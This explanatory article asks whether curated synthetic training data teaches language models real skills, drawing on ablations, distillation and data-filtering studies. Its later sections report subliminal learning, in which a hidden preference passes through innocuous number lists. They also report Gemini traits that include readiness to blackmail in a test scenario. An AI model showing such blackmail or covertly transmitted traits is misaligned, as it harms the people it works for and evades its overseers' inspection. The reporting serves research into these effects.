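# Does curated synthetic data teach language models skills they can use?

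## What is the difference between containing a skill and teaching it?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It learns to do this through training, which adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) until it gives a high probability to each next token in a large body of example text. Developers usually train in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which a company might train a new model on trillions of words of web pages, books and computer code. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a few thousand questions with good answers. After training on those examples, the model tends to answer a question instead of following it with more questions.

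Early models learned mostly from text that people wrote. Synthetic data is training text that a model or a program produced, such as a million addition sums printed by a short script. Curation means selecting or editing that text for quality or for a wanted skill. For example, a developer might sample eight solutions to each maths problem and keep only those with the right final answer. Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A small model that runs on a laptop might train on solutions from one that runs only in a data centre. Many such solutions include a reasoning trace, which is the written steps between the problem and the answer. For 15% of 80, the trace might be "10% is 8, 5% is 4, so 12".

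In an ablation, researchers remove or alter one component, train again and compare the results. For example, they might train one model on solutions with their traces and a second on the same solutions without them. Each training condition in the comparison is called an arm.

Training on curated synthetic data is now common practice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for a graduate course, has a chapter on distillation, generated training data, data curation and their risks. Developers who curate synthetic text usually choose it because it displays a skill they want the model to have. The model may not acquire that skill, and finding out whether it has is harder than seeing the skill in the text.

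### Three claims about one sentence

Maths traces often contain a sentence like "let me check that". *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) prints an example from the training data for a reasoning model of the same name, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January. The problem asks for the whole number n at which a certain minimum sum is also a whole number. The trace derives the sum as √(n⁴ + 289), then continues, "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps". It lists the earlier steps in order without changing any of them, and the algebra goes on to n = 12. Just before the final answer, a second check puts 12 back into the formula and gets √(20,736 + 289) = √21,025 = 145.

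Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on several hundred thousand solutions of this kind and announces that the data taught it to check its work. The announcement could mean any of these:

1. The training data contain checking.
2. The trained model writes checking sentences in its own solutions.
3. The trained model solves problems it has never seen, and solves more of them than it would have without the checking sentences in its training data.

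Anyone can open the dataset and look for checking, but searching for particular phrases is only a rough way to find it. In the DeepSeek trace, a search for "let me check" and "let me verify" finds both passages and counts them alike. One mostly repeats work already on the page, while the other is an independent calculation that would have exposed a mistake in solving for n.

Researchers can test whether the model writes such sentences itself by sampling its solutions and counting how often they appear. A high count is easy to get because fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the example text, whatever its role in the argument. "Let me check that" recurs in nearly the same form across thousands of traces, so the model can learn it as a habit of phrasing. The check that follows differs with every problem and depends on getting the mathematics right. A model can therefore write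 "let me check that", repeat its own wrong sum and declare it correct. Researchers have since trained models that copy the keywords of reasoning without gaining accuracy.

The claim about unseen problems is the one that matters to people who want to use the model. It is also the only causal claim of the three, and neither reading the data nor reading the outputs can establish the cause.

### What has to be compared with what

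What would supply it is a second model. Write *D* for the full training data, *C* for the component in question (here, the checking sentences) and *S* for the score on problems that appear in neither training set. The effect of the component is then

$$\text{effect of } C = S(\text{model trained on } D) - S(\text{model trained on } D \text{ without } C)$$

where both models start from the same base model, the model as it was before the training under study, and where the problems, the final answers, the training settings and the test all stay the same.

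Work on deleting data from trained models has used the same comparison for longer. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, consider a set of training examples successfully removed when the model matches one retrained without them. They apply this definition to a very similar case, in which a developer has trained a model on synthetic maths traces without permission and must now remove their influence. A model that only refuses the questions from that dataset passes a naive test but keeps whatever general ability it gained. Yoon and colleagues would test the model on maths problems unlike the training ones and compare the result with the retrained model's. If the retrained model solves those problems too, the traces were not the source of the ability.

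They also treat training as a random procedure, so the retrained model is a distribution of possible models. One run per arm may therefore not be enough, and a gap of a point or two between two single runs carries little information.

Most published results offer something weaker, a score before training and a score after it. The trouble with this becomes plain if the gain is split in two:

$$S(D) - S(\text{base}) = \big[S(D) - S(D \text{ without } C)\big] + \big[S(D \text{ without } C) - S(\text{base})\big]$$

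Here S(D) is the score of the model trained on *D*. The left side is the before-and-after gain. The first bracket on the right is the effect of the component, and the second is the effect of the rest of the training. In an invented example, the base model scores 40, the model trained on the full data scores 60, and the model trained on the same data without checking sentences scores 57. The before-and-after gain is 20 points, and the checking sentences account for 3 of them.

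The other 17 could have causes unrelated to checking. The model may have learned to put its answer where the marking program looks for it. It has trained on many more maths problems, and some of the test problems may have been among them. It may also write longer responses. The before-and-after score would include all of these effects. The second bracket can also be negative, if the rest of the data does harm, and then the before-and-after score understates the component's effect.

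Holding everything else equal is harder than it sounds, partly because deleting sentences also shortens the training text. The crudest version of the design is answer-only training, which keeps the problems and final answers but removes the traces.

### The imitators of ChatGPT

The difference between copying a model's style and gaining its abilities became hard to ignore in 2023. Developers had been fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and several reported that their models performed nearly as well as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims by fine-tuning base models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. Most of this output came from conversations that users had posted online,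 on topics ranging from coding to fictional cities.

About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model wrote each one. They rated around 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers write that the quality surprised them at first.

Gudibande and colleagues then tested the imitators on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They used exam questions across many subjects, factual questions and short programming tasks. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), the later conference version, added school arithmetic. The imitators trained on conversations did no better than their own base models on any of these benchmarks, and more conversation data did not help. They got worse on factual questions, where the 13-billion-parameter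 model fell from 20% to 15%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

Measurements of style account for the split verdict. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the untrained model did so 13% of the time and the imitator, after 150 million tokens, 81%. A second answer from ChatGPT itself matched the first on this only 83% of the time, so there was almost nothing left to copy. The share of answers in an authoritative tone went from 57% to 98%. In one example, on a technical question about machine learning, the imitator's answer has the same opening overview, list of differences and closing summary as ChatGPT's, and the researchers marked all of its content as wrong. Crowd workers without the expertise to notice were, in effect, grading whether the model reproduced the pattern. (The researchers had left coding prompts out of the human test, since crowd workers could not review them reliably.)

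In the paper, imitation improved the 13-billion-parameter model's factual accuracy when the training data resembled the test. Fine-tuning on just 6,000 factual questions and answers, which ChatGPT had written in the manner of the test, raised the model's score from 20% to 27%, compared with ChatGPT's 31%. Broad conversation data failed on tasks that the conversations barely covered. These results support a narrower conclusion than the one people often remember, that imitation teaches only style.

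The tables in the 2024 version also show why control arms matter. Training on 200,000 summaries by ChatGPT raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 22.1 to 29.2 on a news-summary test that scores word overlap with a reference summary. But the same model trained on general conversations, in which only about 4% of sampled requests asked for a summary, reached 28.7, so nearly all of the gain was available without the ChatGPT summaries. On factual questions, the before-and-after comparison instead understates the benefit of targeted data, which put the model 5 points above its base but 12 points above the conversation-trained model. These are not strict ablations, because the datasets differ in size and in much else, but they show how far a before-and-after score can mislead in either direction.

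Gudibande and colleagues concluded that pretraining supplies most of a model's capability and that light fine-tuning mainly helps the model use what it already has. Larger base models scored higher, which fits that view. They also suspected that a mismatch between conversational training data and exam-style tests lowered scores, so the tests may have missed a small real gain. By 2024 they had softened their wording, from calling imitation "a false promise" to saying that it falls short of its full promise.

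### The students of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released a set of student models that were much harder to dismiss as mimics. Their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had learned to write long reasoning traces largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and receives a reward for good ones. To build the training set, DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each reasoning problem from an intermediate version of the teacher. It kept the correct ones, except for those that mixed languages or were otherwise hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, translation and other general tasks. It then fine-tuned open models from the Qwen and Llama families on the combined set, by imitation alone.

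According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the student with 7 billion parameters solved 55.5% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, and the 32-billion one solved 72.6%. GPT-4o, at the time a leading commercial model without long traces, managed 9.3%. A comparison with other companies' models does not show how far the students had moved, though. For that one needs their base models, which for the two smallest students were Qwen2.5-Math models that had already had heavy pretraining on mathematics. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports both under one testing setup. The figures are percentages solved, averaged over single attempts:

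| Test | 1.5B base | 1.5B student | 7B base | 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 11.3 | 28.7 | 20.7 | 52.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 39.0 |
| AMC 2023 (an easier contest) | 44.0 | 71.5 | 56.2 | 91.5 |
| MATH-500 (mixed competition problems) | 51.7 | 84.9 | 64.3 | 94.1 |
| Olympiad problems | 26.0 | 52.4 | 29.0 | 67.3 |

Gains of 30 points are far larger than the run-to-run variation, which is around five points on an AIME year of only 30 problems. Memorised test questions are not a good explanation either. The 2025 AIME took place in February, after the students were public, and the 7-billion-parameter student still more than quadrupled its base model's score. Related problems may well have circulated earlier, so some overlap with the training data is possible.

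Something in DeepSeek's recipe did much more than ordinary instruction training on mathematics. *ScaleDiff* (2025) compares DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Qwen's developers made by further training the same base model to follow instructions. DeepSeek's student scored 41.7 on AIME 2025, and Qwen's version scored 11.3. On a harder contest, the Harvard-MIT tournament of February 2025, they scored 25.0 and 2.0. Reinforcement learning without a teacher also did less well than distillation. When DeepSeek applied it at large scale directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, the model reached 47.0 on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6 for the distilled student of that size.

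DeepSeek's results contradict the strong reading of the 2023 result, that a student learns its teacher's style and little else. They are easier to reconcile with the result itself, because DeepSeek's recipe met nearly every condition under which Gudibande and colleagues had expected imitation to work. About three quarters of the examples were mathematics and code, the kinds of task on which the students then did well. The base models were far stronger than those of 2023. The dataset had roughly 4.3 billion tokens (804,745 examples at an average of 5,355 tokens each), nearly thirty times the largest amount in the earlier study.

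These scores cannot isolate the effect of the traces because the training data supplied correct answers, a large volume of examples, well-chosen problems and long traces with phrases like "let me check my steps" all at once. The comparisons above set the finished student beside its untrained base, a sibling fine-tuned on other data, or a model trained by reinforcement learning. None compares it with a second student trained on the same problems and answers without the traces.

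## Does inspecting a dataset show what a model will learn from it?

Training a second student for comparison takes time and computing power. Inspecting the data takes far less of both, so developers usually start there and base many curation decisions on inspection alone.

The most direct way to inspect a dataset is to read it, but nobody can read billions of tokens, so people read samples, often ones that an automatic score has singled out. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares several filters for web text. The researchers read the 20 documents that rose furthest and the 20 that fell furthest in the ranking when they changed filters, to learn whether a filter responded to grammar, content or stray symbols. They then trained a billion-parameter model on the filtered text to see what difference the filters made.

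The automatic methods also start from the text. A quality classifier is a small program trained to distinguish a trusted collection from ordinary web pages, and it scores each new document by how closely it resembles the trusted collection. A model judge is a language model that grades a document using a scoring guide, say from 1 to 5. Similarity measures compare two bodies of text, for instance by the share of vocabulary they have in common.

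None of these methods takes the student into account. What a student learns also depends on what it could already do, the training settings and the rest of the data.

### What a quality classifier measures

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied the standard way of using a quality classifier for pretraining data. A developer trains it to separate a small trusted set from a huge web crawl, scores the whole crawl and keeps only the top fraction. If the classifier is as accurate as it can be, its score for a document *x* is

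$$s(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_T(x) + p_W(x)}$$

where *p_T* is the probability of the document in the trusted set and *p_W* its probability on the web. Only the ratio of the two matters. Suppose one kind of document turns up 8 times per billion in both collections, and another once per billion in the trusted set and 0.1 times on the web. The first scores 0.5 and the second 0.91, although the first is eight times as typical of the trusted set. A high score therefore means "unlike most of the web" as much as "like the trusted set".

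Nait Saada and colleagues trained models of 350 million parameters on crawls filtered more and more strictly. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But with every trusted set except ARC-Easy itself, the models first got better at predicting the trusted text as filtering became stricter, then got worse. With two of the sets, strict filtering left the model worse at predicting the trusted text than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. Training on the filtered crawl could also beat training on the trusted set itself, even when that set was large enough to train on.

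Their explanation is that trusted sets also contain poor documents, which the classifier gives low scores because they resemble web text. So the scores were useful, but the common belief that they work by picking out text resembling the trusted set was wrong. The scores also didn't show how strictly to filter. When the trusted set consisted of mathematical web pages, the strictest filter lowered accuracy, probably because the remaining text was too specialised.

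### OpenThoughts: a thousand ablations

The most thorough test of curation choices for reasoning data comes from OpenThoughts, a project that publishes open datasets for training reasoning models. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) report more than 1,000 controlled experiments. To test each option, they fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 questions with a teacher model's reasoning traces and answers, then averaged its scores on eight tests of maths, code and science. They varied one step of the recipe at a time and generally kept the best option before moving to the next.

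| Step (type of data) | One arm | Score | Another arm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions (code) | Best source | 38.8 | Worst source | 21.6 |
| Mixing sources (code) | Best 2 | 41.3 | Best 16 | 36.4 |
| Choosing questions (maths) | Those that drew the longest responses from a model | 41.9 | Those that a quality classifier scored highest | 35.6 |
| Checking answers (maths) | Answers that a model verified | 40.0 | Random answers, same number | 41.6 |
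| Teacher (code) | QwQ-32B | 44.2 | DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 |

Standard errors are about half a point, so the 17-point gap between question sources is too large to be due to chance. But Guha and colleagues found no rule that would have identified the good sources in advance. Training on questions written by a language model led to a score of 58.8 on the maths tests, compared with 58.5 for human-written questions. Simple ways of generating questions did about as well as elaborate ones.

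Curators also look for variety, but mixing 16 sources of code questions lowered the score by 5 points compared with mixing two. This is an imperfect test of variety, because every added source was also ranked lower.

Some kinds of inspection did work. For code, the best way to choose questions was to have a model rate their difficulty and keep the hardest. For maths and science, it was to have a model answer each question and keep those with the longest responses. The best filters beat random selection by about 6 points for code and 4 for maths. The classifier in the table had learned to tell one of the best maths sources from the worst, but filtering by response length worked much better.

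Keeping only verified answers does not necessarily make a dataset better for training. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 maths answers, had a model verify them and trained a student model on 31,600 that passed. It did slightly worse than a student trained on a random half. Training on all 63,200 unchecked answers gave a score of 41.9. Other filters did better for code and science, but filtering did not improve results enough in any domain to justify discarding answers. This may be because a checker rejects more answers to hard questions, and hard questions were the useful ones.

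The best teacher was just as hard to predict. DeepSeek-R1 outscores QwQ-32B on several of the tests, by 9 points on a programming contest benchmark and by 23 on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, but QwQ-32B produced better students for maths, code and science data. A third teacher, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, produced a student that averaged 29.0 and scored 0.5 on the code tests. How useful a teacher's text is may depend on which student is trained on it.

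Guha and colleagues then combined their choices in a dataset of 1.2 million examples. The resulting model solved 53.3% of AIME 2025 problems, compared with 8.0% for its base model and 38.0% for DeepSeek's student model of the same size. They had kept that test out of all the earlier experiments, so they could not have tuned the recipe to it. The ranking of individual choices is less certain to hold for other models or amounts of data, because every training run they compared started from the same model and nearly all used the same amount of data. Picking the best of dozens of runs also tends to exaggerate small differences.

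### A label that fine-tuning did not respect

A model can learn to write insecure code from examples marked "DO NOT USE", even though someone reading the dataset would expect it to learn to avoid such code. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on insecure code, with such warnings in one arm and without them in another. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code in 16.7% of its answers to new requests. Afterwards the rate was 83.3% without warnings and 76.7% with them, and every answer in the warning arm also reproduced the warning.

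The model had learned to reproduce the warning and the insecure code together, as one pattern. The rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests small samples, so the result does not show that warnings make no difference at all. But the rise from 16.7% is too large to attribute to chance, and someone reading the data would have predicted a fall.

### Subliminal learning

The insecure code in that dataset was at least visible. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described cases where a student model learns something that leaves no recognisable sign in its training text, and they called this subliminal learning. They found it in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in an open Qwen model. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the procedure with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) to find out when it works.

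The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves wolves, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any completion that has the wrong format or contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The 10,000 examples that remain look like "412, 533, 654". The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on these lists, without the instruction about wolves. They then give it 50 prompts, 100 times each, and count the responses that contain "wolf". The rate rose from 8.9% before fine-tuning to 50.4% after. When the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) called the model ChatGPT during both fine-tuning and testing, the rate reached 97.9%.

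The instruction to prefer wolves slightly changes how often the teacher produces each digit, and the student is trained to match those digits. Nief and colleagues think the student does so partly by taking on the preference for wolves. This would also explain why the effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters (a shared initialisation). In a model that starts from different parameters, the same digits need not be connected with wolves.

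The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each original matrix of parameters *W*₀ and learns a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here *B* and *A* are two thin matrices, *α* scales the correction, and the rank *r* limits how complex it can be. With the standard Qwen system prompt, the wolf rate was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the parameters instead. It also largely disappeared when they changed the system prompt between training and testing. With an empty prompt, the rank-32 student answered "wolf" 12.9% of the time. Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

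The paper's title goes further than its evidence on the GPT models. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether those results also depend on LoRA. Lists of this kind changed a student model at one LoRA rank and barely changed it at another, so inspecting the lists alone could not have shown how much the student would change.

Visible patterns and changes in the model can therefore occur in any combination:

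| | The model gained the trait or skill | The model did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Pattern visible in the data** | Hard code questions improved the student by about 6 points over random ones (Guha and colleagues) | Verified maths answers brought no gain over unverified ones (Guha and colleagues) |
| **No visible pattern** | Number lists raised "wolf" responses from 8.9% to 50.4% (Nief and colleagues) | Number lists passed no preference to Llama 3.1 (Nief and colleagues) |

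### Why removing examples may not remove a trait

If inspection reliably found the examples responsible for a trait, deleting them should remove it. A team at Google DeepMind tried this with the company's Gemini models. They had reason to think that the cause lay in the fine-tuning data. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or fine-tuning by imitation) found that released Gemini models scored about the same on a range of safety tests as versions that had only gone through pretraining and fine-tuning.

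In June 2026 the team followed this with Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal account of preliminary results. Two of the traits it covers are date confusion, in which Gemini doubts that the year is 2026, and a readiness to commit blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo, an open model that showed neither trait. They collected responses to these prompts from several teacher models and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set. Both traits persisted when the teacher was Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely went away with responses from other companies' models or with Olmo's original training responses. Since the prompts were the same each time, the difference had to come from the responses.

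The team then looked for the prompts that mattered. For date confusion they picked out the 734 whose responses mentioned a date, and for blackmail the 540 whose responses involved role-play. For each group they compared these arms:

- With Gemini's responses on the selected prompts and Olmo's on all the others, the trait appeared.
- With Olmo's responses on the selected prompts and Gemini's on all the others, the trait did not appear.
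- With the selected prompts deleted and Gemini's responses on all the others, the trait stayed almost as strong as before.

A small group of examples was enough to produce the trait. Changing the teacher for that group prevented it, but deleting the group had almost no effect. The team thinks that after the deletion, the student still learns the trait from similar behaviour elsewhere in Gemini's responses. Olmo's responses instead give the student different behaviour to imitate in the situations the group covers. Subliminal learning is a poor explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash do not share an initialisation.

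This complicates the formula for the effect of a component, because "the data without *C*" can mean that *C* is removed or that it is replaced with other data. Here, removing and replacing the same examples led to opposite conclusions about their effect.

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee ran a wider test on Olmo. They scored about 25,000 fine-tuning examples by how much each was likely to contribute to each of seven habits, such as writing in bold, presenting both sides of a question or telling users that their feelings are valid. To score them, they tried a model judge, detectors that read the model's internal activity, and estimates of each example's influence. Then they deleted the 10% or 25% with the highest scores and trained the model again. For most habits, this worked no better than deleting examples at random.

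Bold type is easy to see in a dataset, but when Rosser and Lee removed every bold marker from the training text, the share of the model's answers containing bold did not fall. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feelings", yet deleting 10% of the data did not make that combination any rarer in the model's answers. Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that Olmo had learned them earlier in training, and that almost any chat-like data would bring them out.

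Filtering worked in two cases. In one, training on coding problems alone did not produce the habit of refusing harmful requests. In the other, Rosser and Lee built a test by mixing 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.72% of the time. Deleting half the data at random reduced this to 13.94%. A model judge flagged half the data, including 5,837 of the 6,000 bad examples, and deleting that half reduced the rate to zero. Inspection worked here because the trait came from one distinct block of data that a reader could recognise.

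The main experiments used a light form of fine-tuning on 1% of Olmo's data. The resulting model gave a usable answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published version, so full-scale training could give different results.

### Measures that predicted performance

Inspection works better for judging how well the training text covers the text the model will work on. In *Measuring the gap*, Cornelius and Rinaldi (2026) trained small models to find names, dates, addresses and contact details in medical notes so that hospitals can remove them. Real notes are confidential, so five language models wrote synthetic ones and a sixth rated their quality from 1 to 5.

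The trained models had an F1 score of 0.997 for finding addresses in synthetic test notes, but only 0.027 in real hospital notes. (F1 combines the share of marked items that are correct with the share of items present that were found, and 1 is perfect.) For dates, which people write in fairly regular ways, the score fell from 0.945 to 0.430.

Cornelius and Rinaldi then asked which properties of the text went with such losses. They computed 24 measures of drift, or difference, between each training set and each test set. One is vocabulary overlap, the number of distinct words that two sets share divided by the number that occur in either. Another is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their word frequencies *P* and *Q*:

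$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac12\sum_w Q(w)\log\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

It is zero when every word *w* is equally frequent in both sets and grows as the frequencies diverge.

Across all the datasets, the correlation with lost performance was moderate, at 0.54 for the divergence and −0.47 for vocabulary overlap. Part of that correlation reflects the expected difference between testing a model on the kind of text it was trained on and testing it on another kind. The measures predicted the loss better in ablations that varied the synthetic data by quality mark, by the model that wrote it and by how much real text was mixed in. In those ablations, the correlation for vocabulary overlap reached −0.78, which corresponds to about 60% of the variation in performance loss. Differences in punctuation and capital letters, which a human reader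 notices at once, predicted little.

The judge's marks were less dependable. Training only on notes with the top mark helped with names and dates but made hardly any difference for addresses and contact details. A judge can give a well-written note the top mark even if its addresses don't look like those in a particular hospital's records. The drift measures do use samples of the target text, but these don't need labels.

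### Using small training runs to check the inspection

Inspecting a dataset can establish facts about its text, such as whether a trace contains an arithmetic error, whether a test question has slipped into the training set, or whether the vocabulary matches the intended use. Only a training run can show whether any of these facts matters to a particular student model, and by how much. A training run is also needed to show that a harmless-looking dataset passes on nothing unwanted, and it can show this only for the traits and prompts that someone thinks to test.

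The training run does not have to be full size. Guha and colleagues used runs on 31,600 examples each to design a dataset nearly forty times as large. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on language models for phones and other small devices, describes using training runs to select a classifier's trusted examples. People normally choose these examples by judgement and find out whether they chose well only after an expensive training run. The MiniCPM4 team first tested candidate sets in a cheaper training procedure and gave the classifier only those that had clearly improved a model.

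Nait Saada and colleagues propose a definition of quality that depends on training. Dataset A counts as cleaner than dataset B if a model trained on A does better on B than a model trained on B does. This could not happen with perfect training, so when it does, A must be easier to learn from. Small models were enough to detect the effect in text the researchers had deliberately corrupted. But when they applied the same test to subsets that quality classifiers had ranked from worst to best, the results did not reproduce that ranking.

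## Can a model memorise a text and still be unable to use it?

A model can reproduce a training document word for word and still fail to answer a simple question about it. This is clearest for factual knowledge, because researchers can test a model on facts they invented, such as the birthday of a person they made up. That birthday appears nowhere on the web, so a model that gives it correctly either guessed or got it from the researchers' text.

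### A hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up 100,000 people and gave each one six attributes: a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and the employer's home city. A program wrote a biography of each person with one sentence per attribute, each from one of about 50 templates. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. A Llama model wrote a second, more natural set of biographies from the same attributes.

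Allen-Zhu and Li trained small language models from scratch on these biographies alone. They fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half. Fine-tuning could teach a model what the questions look like and what kind of answer to give, but the model could learn the answers for the tested people only from the biographies.

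The model trained on a single version of each template biography, repeated about 540 times. It learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. It could also learn the answers to nearly all the fine-tuning questions, which covered half of the people. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half, and more than half of those correct answers were birth dates. A model more than five times the size still failed after 1,350 repetitions.

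The result was very different when Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from the start on a mixture of all the biographies and the questions about half the people. On questions about the other half, these models scored 86.6% with the template biographies and 77.7% with Llama's. During training, the model first learned the answers to the questions, then the biographies of the same people, and only later learned to answer questions about everyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a pupil who studies for the test. Questions made up 80% of the mixture, far more than in ordinary pretraining data.

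### Five versions of the same facts

Developers can seldom write questions about half of everything a model should be able to answer. Rewriting the source text is easier, and for the template biographies it worked even better than early questions:

| Biographies used in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half (%) |
|---|---|
| One version, sentences in the standard order | 9.7 |
| One version, sentences in a random order | 4.4 |
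| Five wordings, standard order | 41 |
| One wording, five random orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6 |

Every model was trained for the same number of steps, so a model given five versions of a biography was trained on each version about 108 times instead of 540. The gain therefore came from variety rather than more training. The versions differed only in how they presented the same facts, unlike in the OpenThoughts experiments, where mixing many sources of questions lowered scores.

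To find out why this helps, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's internal activity at one point in a text. They froze the pretrained model, apart from a slight adjustment to how it takes in words, and placed probes just before each of the six attributes. If a probe can predict Anya's employer near the start of her biography, the model must have connected the employer with her name.

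In the model trained on one version, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled versions, probes for all six attributes were close to 100% accurate from the first position, before the text had mentioned any of them. Across all the ways of varying the text, the accuracy of another set of probes, which were given only the person's name, closely followed the model's accuracy on questions.

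The reason lies in what next-token prediction requires. When the employer always comes fifth, training rewards the model for estimating

$$P(\text{employer} \mid \text{name, birth date, birth city, university, subject})$$

while a question about the employer needs

$$P(\text{employer} \mid \text{name})$$

A model can predict a person's employer correctly in the text without learning to connect it to the person's name. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, or about 13 million combinations for 100,000 people. The date and city together identify more than 99% of the people, so the model could ignore the name and still predict the employer. When the sentences come in a different order each time, the employer sometimes appears first, with only the name before it, so the model has to connect the two directly. Birth dates were the partial exception in the single-version arm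 because they always came straight after the name.

Synthetic rewriting can therefore be useful even when it adds no facts, because it changes which predictions the model has to make during training. The rewriting program takes the facts from the source text, so it does not need to have learned them beforehand. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting rare but important material before pretraining, because fine-tuning is often too late to fix how a model has stored it.

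A model can learn to use a fact it has seen in only one wording if similar facts appear in varied wordings elsewhere in its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li added five varied biographies for each of 100,000 other people and fine-tuned the model only on questions about those people. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although each of them still had only one biography. With biographies written by Llama, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect.

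These were small models trained on random, unconnected facts. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results in follow-up work with a billion-parameter model and data on 20 million people, but that is still very different from a commercial model trained on the web.

### The reversal curse

Each of these biographies starts with the person's name, however the later sentences are shuffled. But someone can also give a model a description and ask for the name. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Reversal Curse* by fine-tuning GPT-3, a commercial model with up to 175 billion parameters, on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact, all with the name and the description in the same order.

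When the name came before the description in training, the largest model could supply the description from the name 50.0% of the time, but the name from the description 0.0% of the time. When the description came first, it could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name 0.1% of the time. For facts trained with the name first, the model, when given the description, assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. More data, different training settings and examples of other facts in both orders did not help.

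The same models can reverse a fact when it appears in the prompt, so they can draw the inference, but training did not store the fact in a form that works in both directions. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" adjusts the model to predict B after A without rewarding it for predicting A after B. They also point out that Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch, even with varied text. Rewriting a text therefore helps only with the kinds of variation that the rewrites contain.

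Evidence from real facts is weaker because nobody outside the company knows exactly what a commercial model trained on. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, when given the parents it had named, identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. GPT-4 may have learned to withhold information about private individuals, so the researchers also tested Llama models without that kind of training. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

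Later work showed that the failure depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained with a different objective, reached about 80% accuracy on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept the usual objective but changed the data, training models on each text both forwards and backwards while leaving chosen strings such as names intact. These models performed much better on reversal tasks. A program can make the reversed copies without processing the text's meaning.

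Letting the model see text on both sides of a gap does not always solve the problem. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a model to fill in masked words. It did well on birth dates and subjects of study but poorly on the other attributes. They think it learned to predict masked words from their neighbours, such as "Bellevue" from "WA", instead of from the person's name.

### Learning from a small collection of documents

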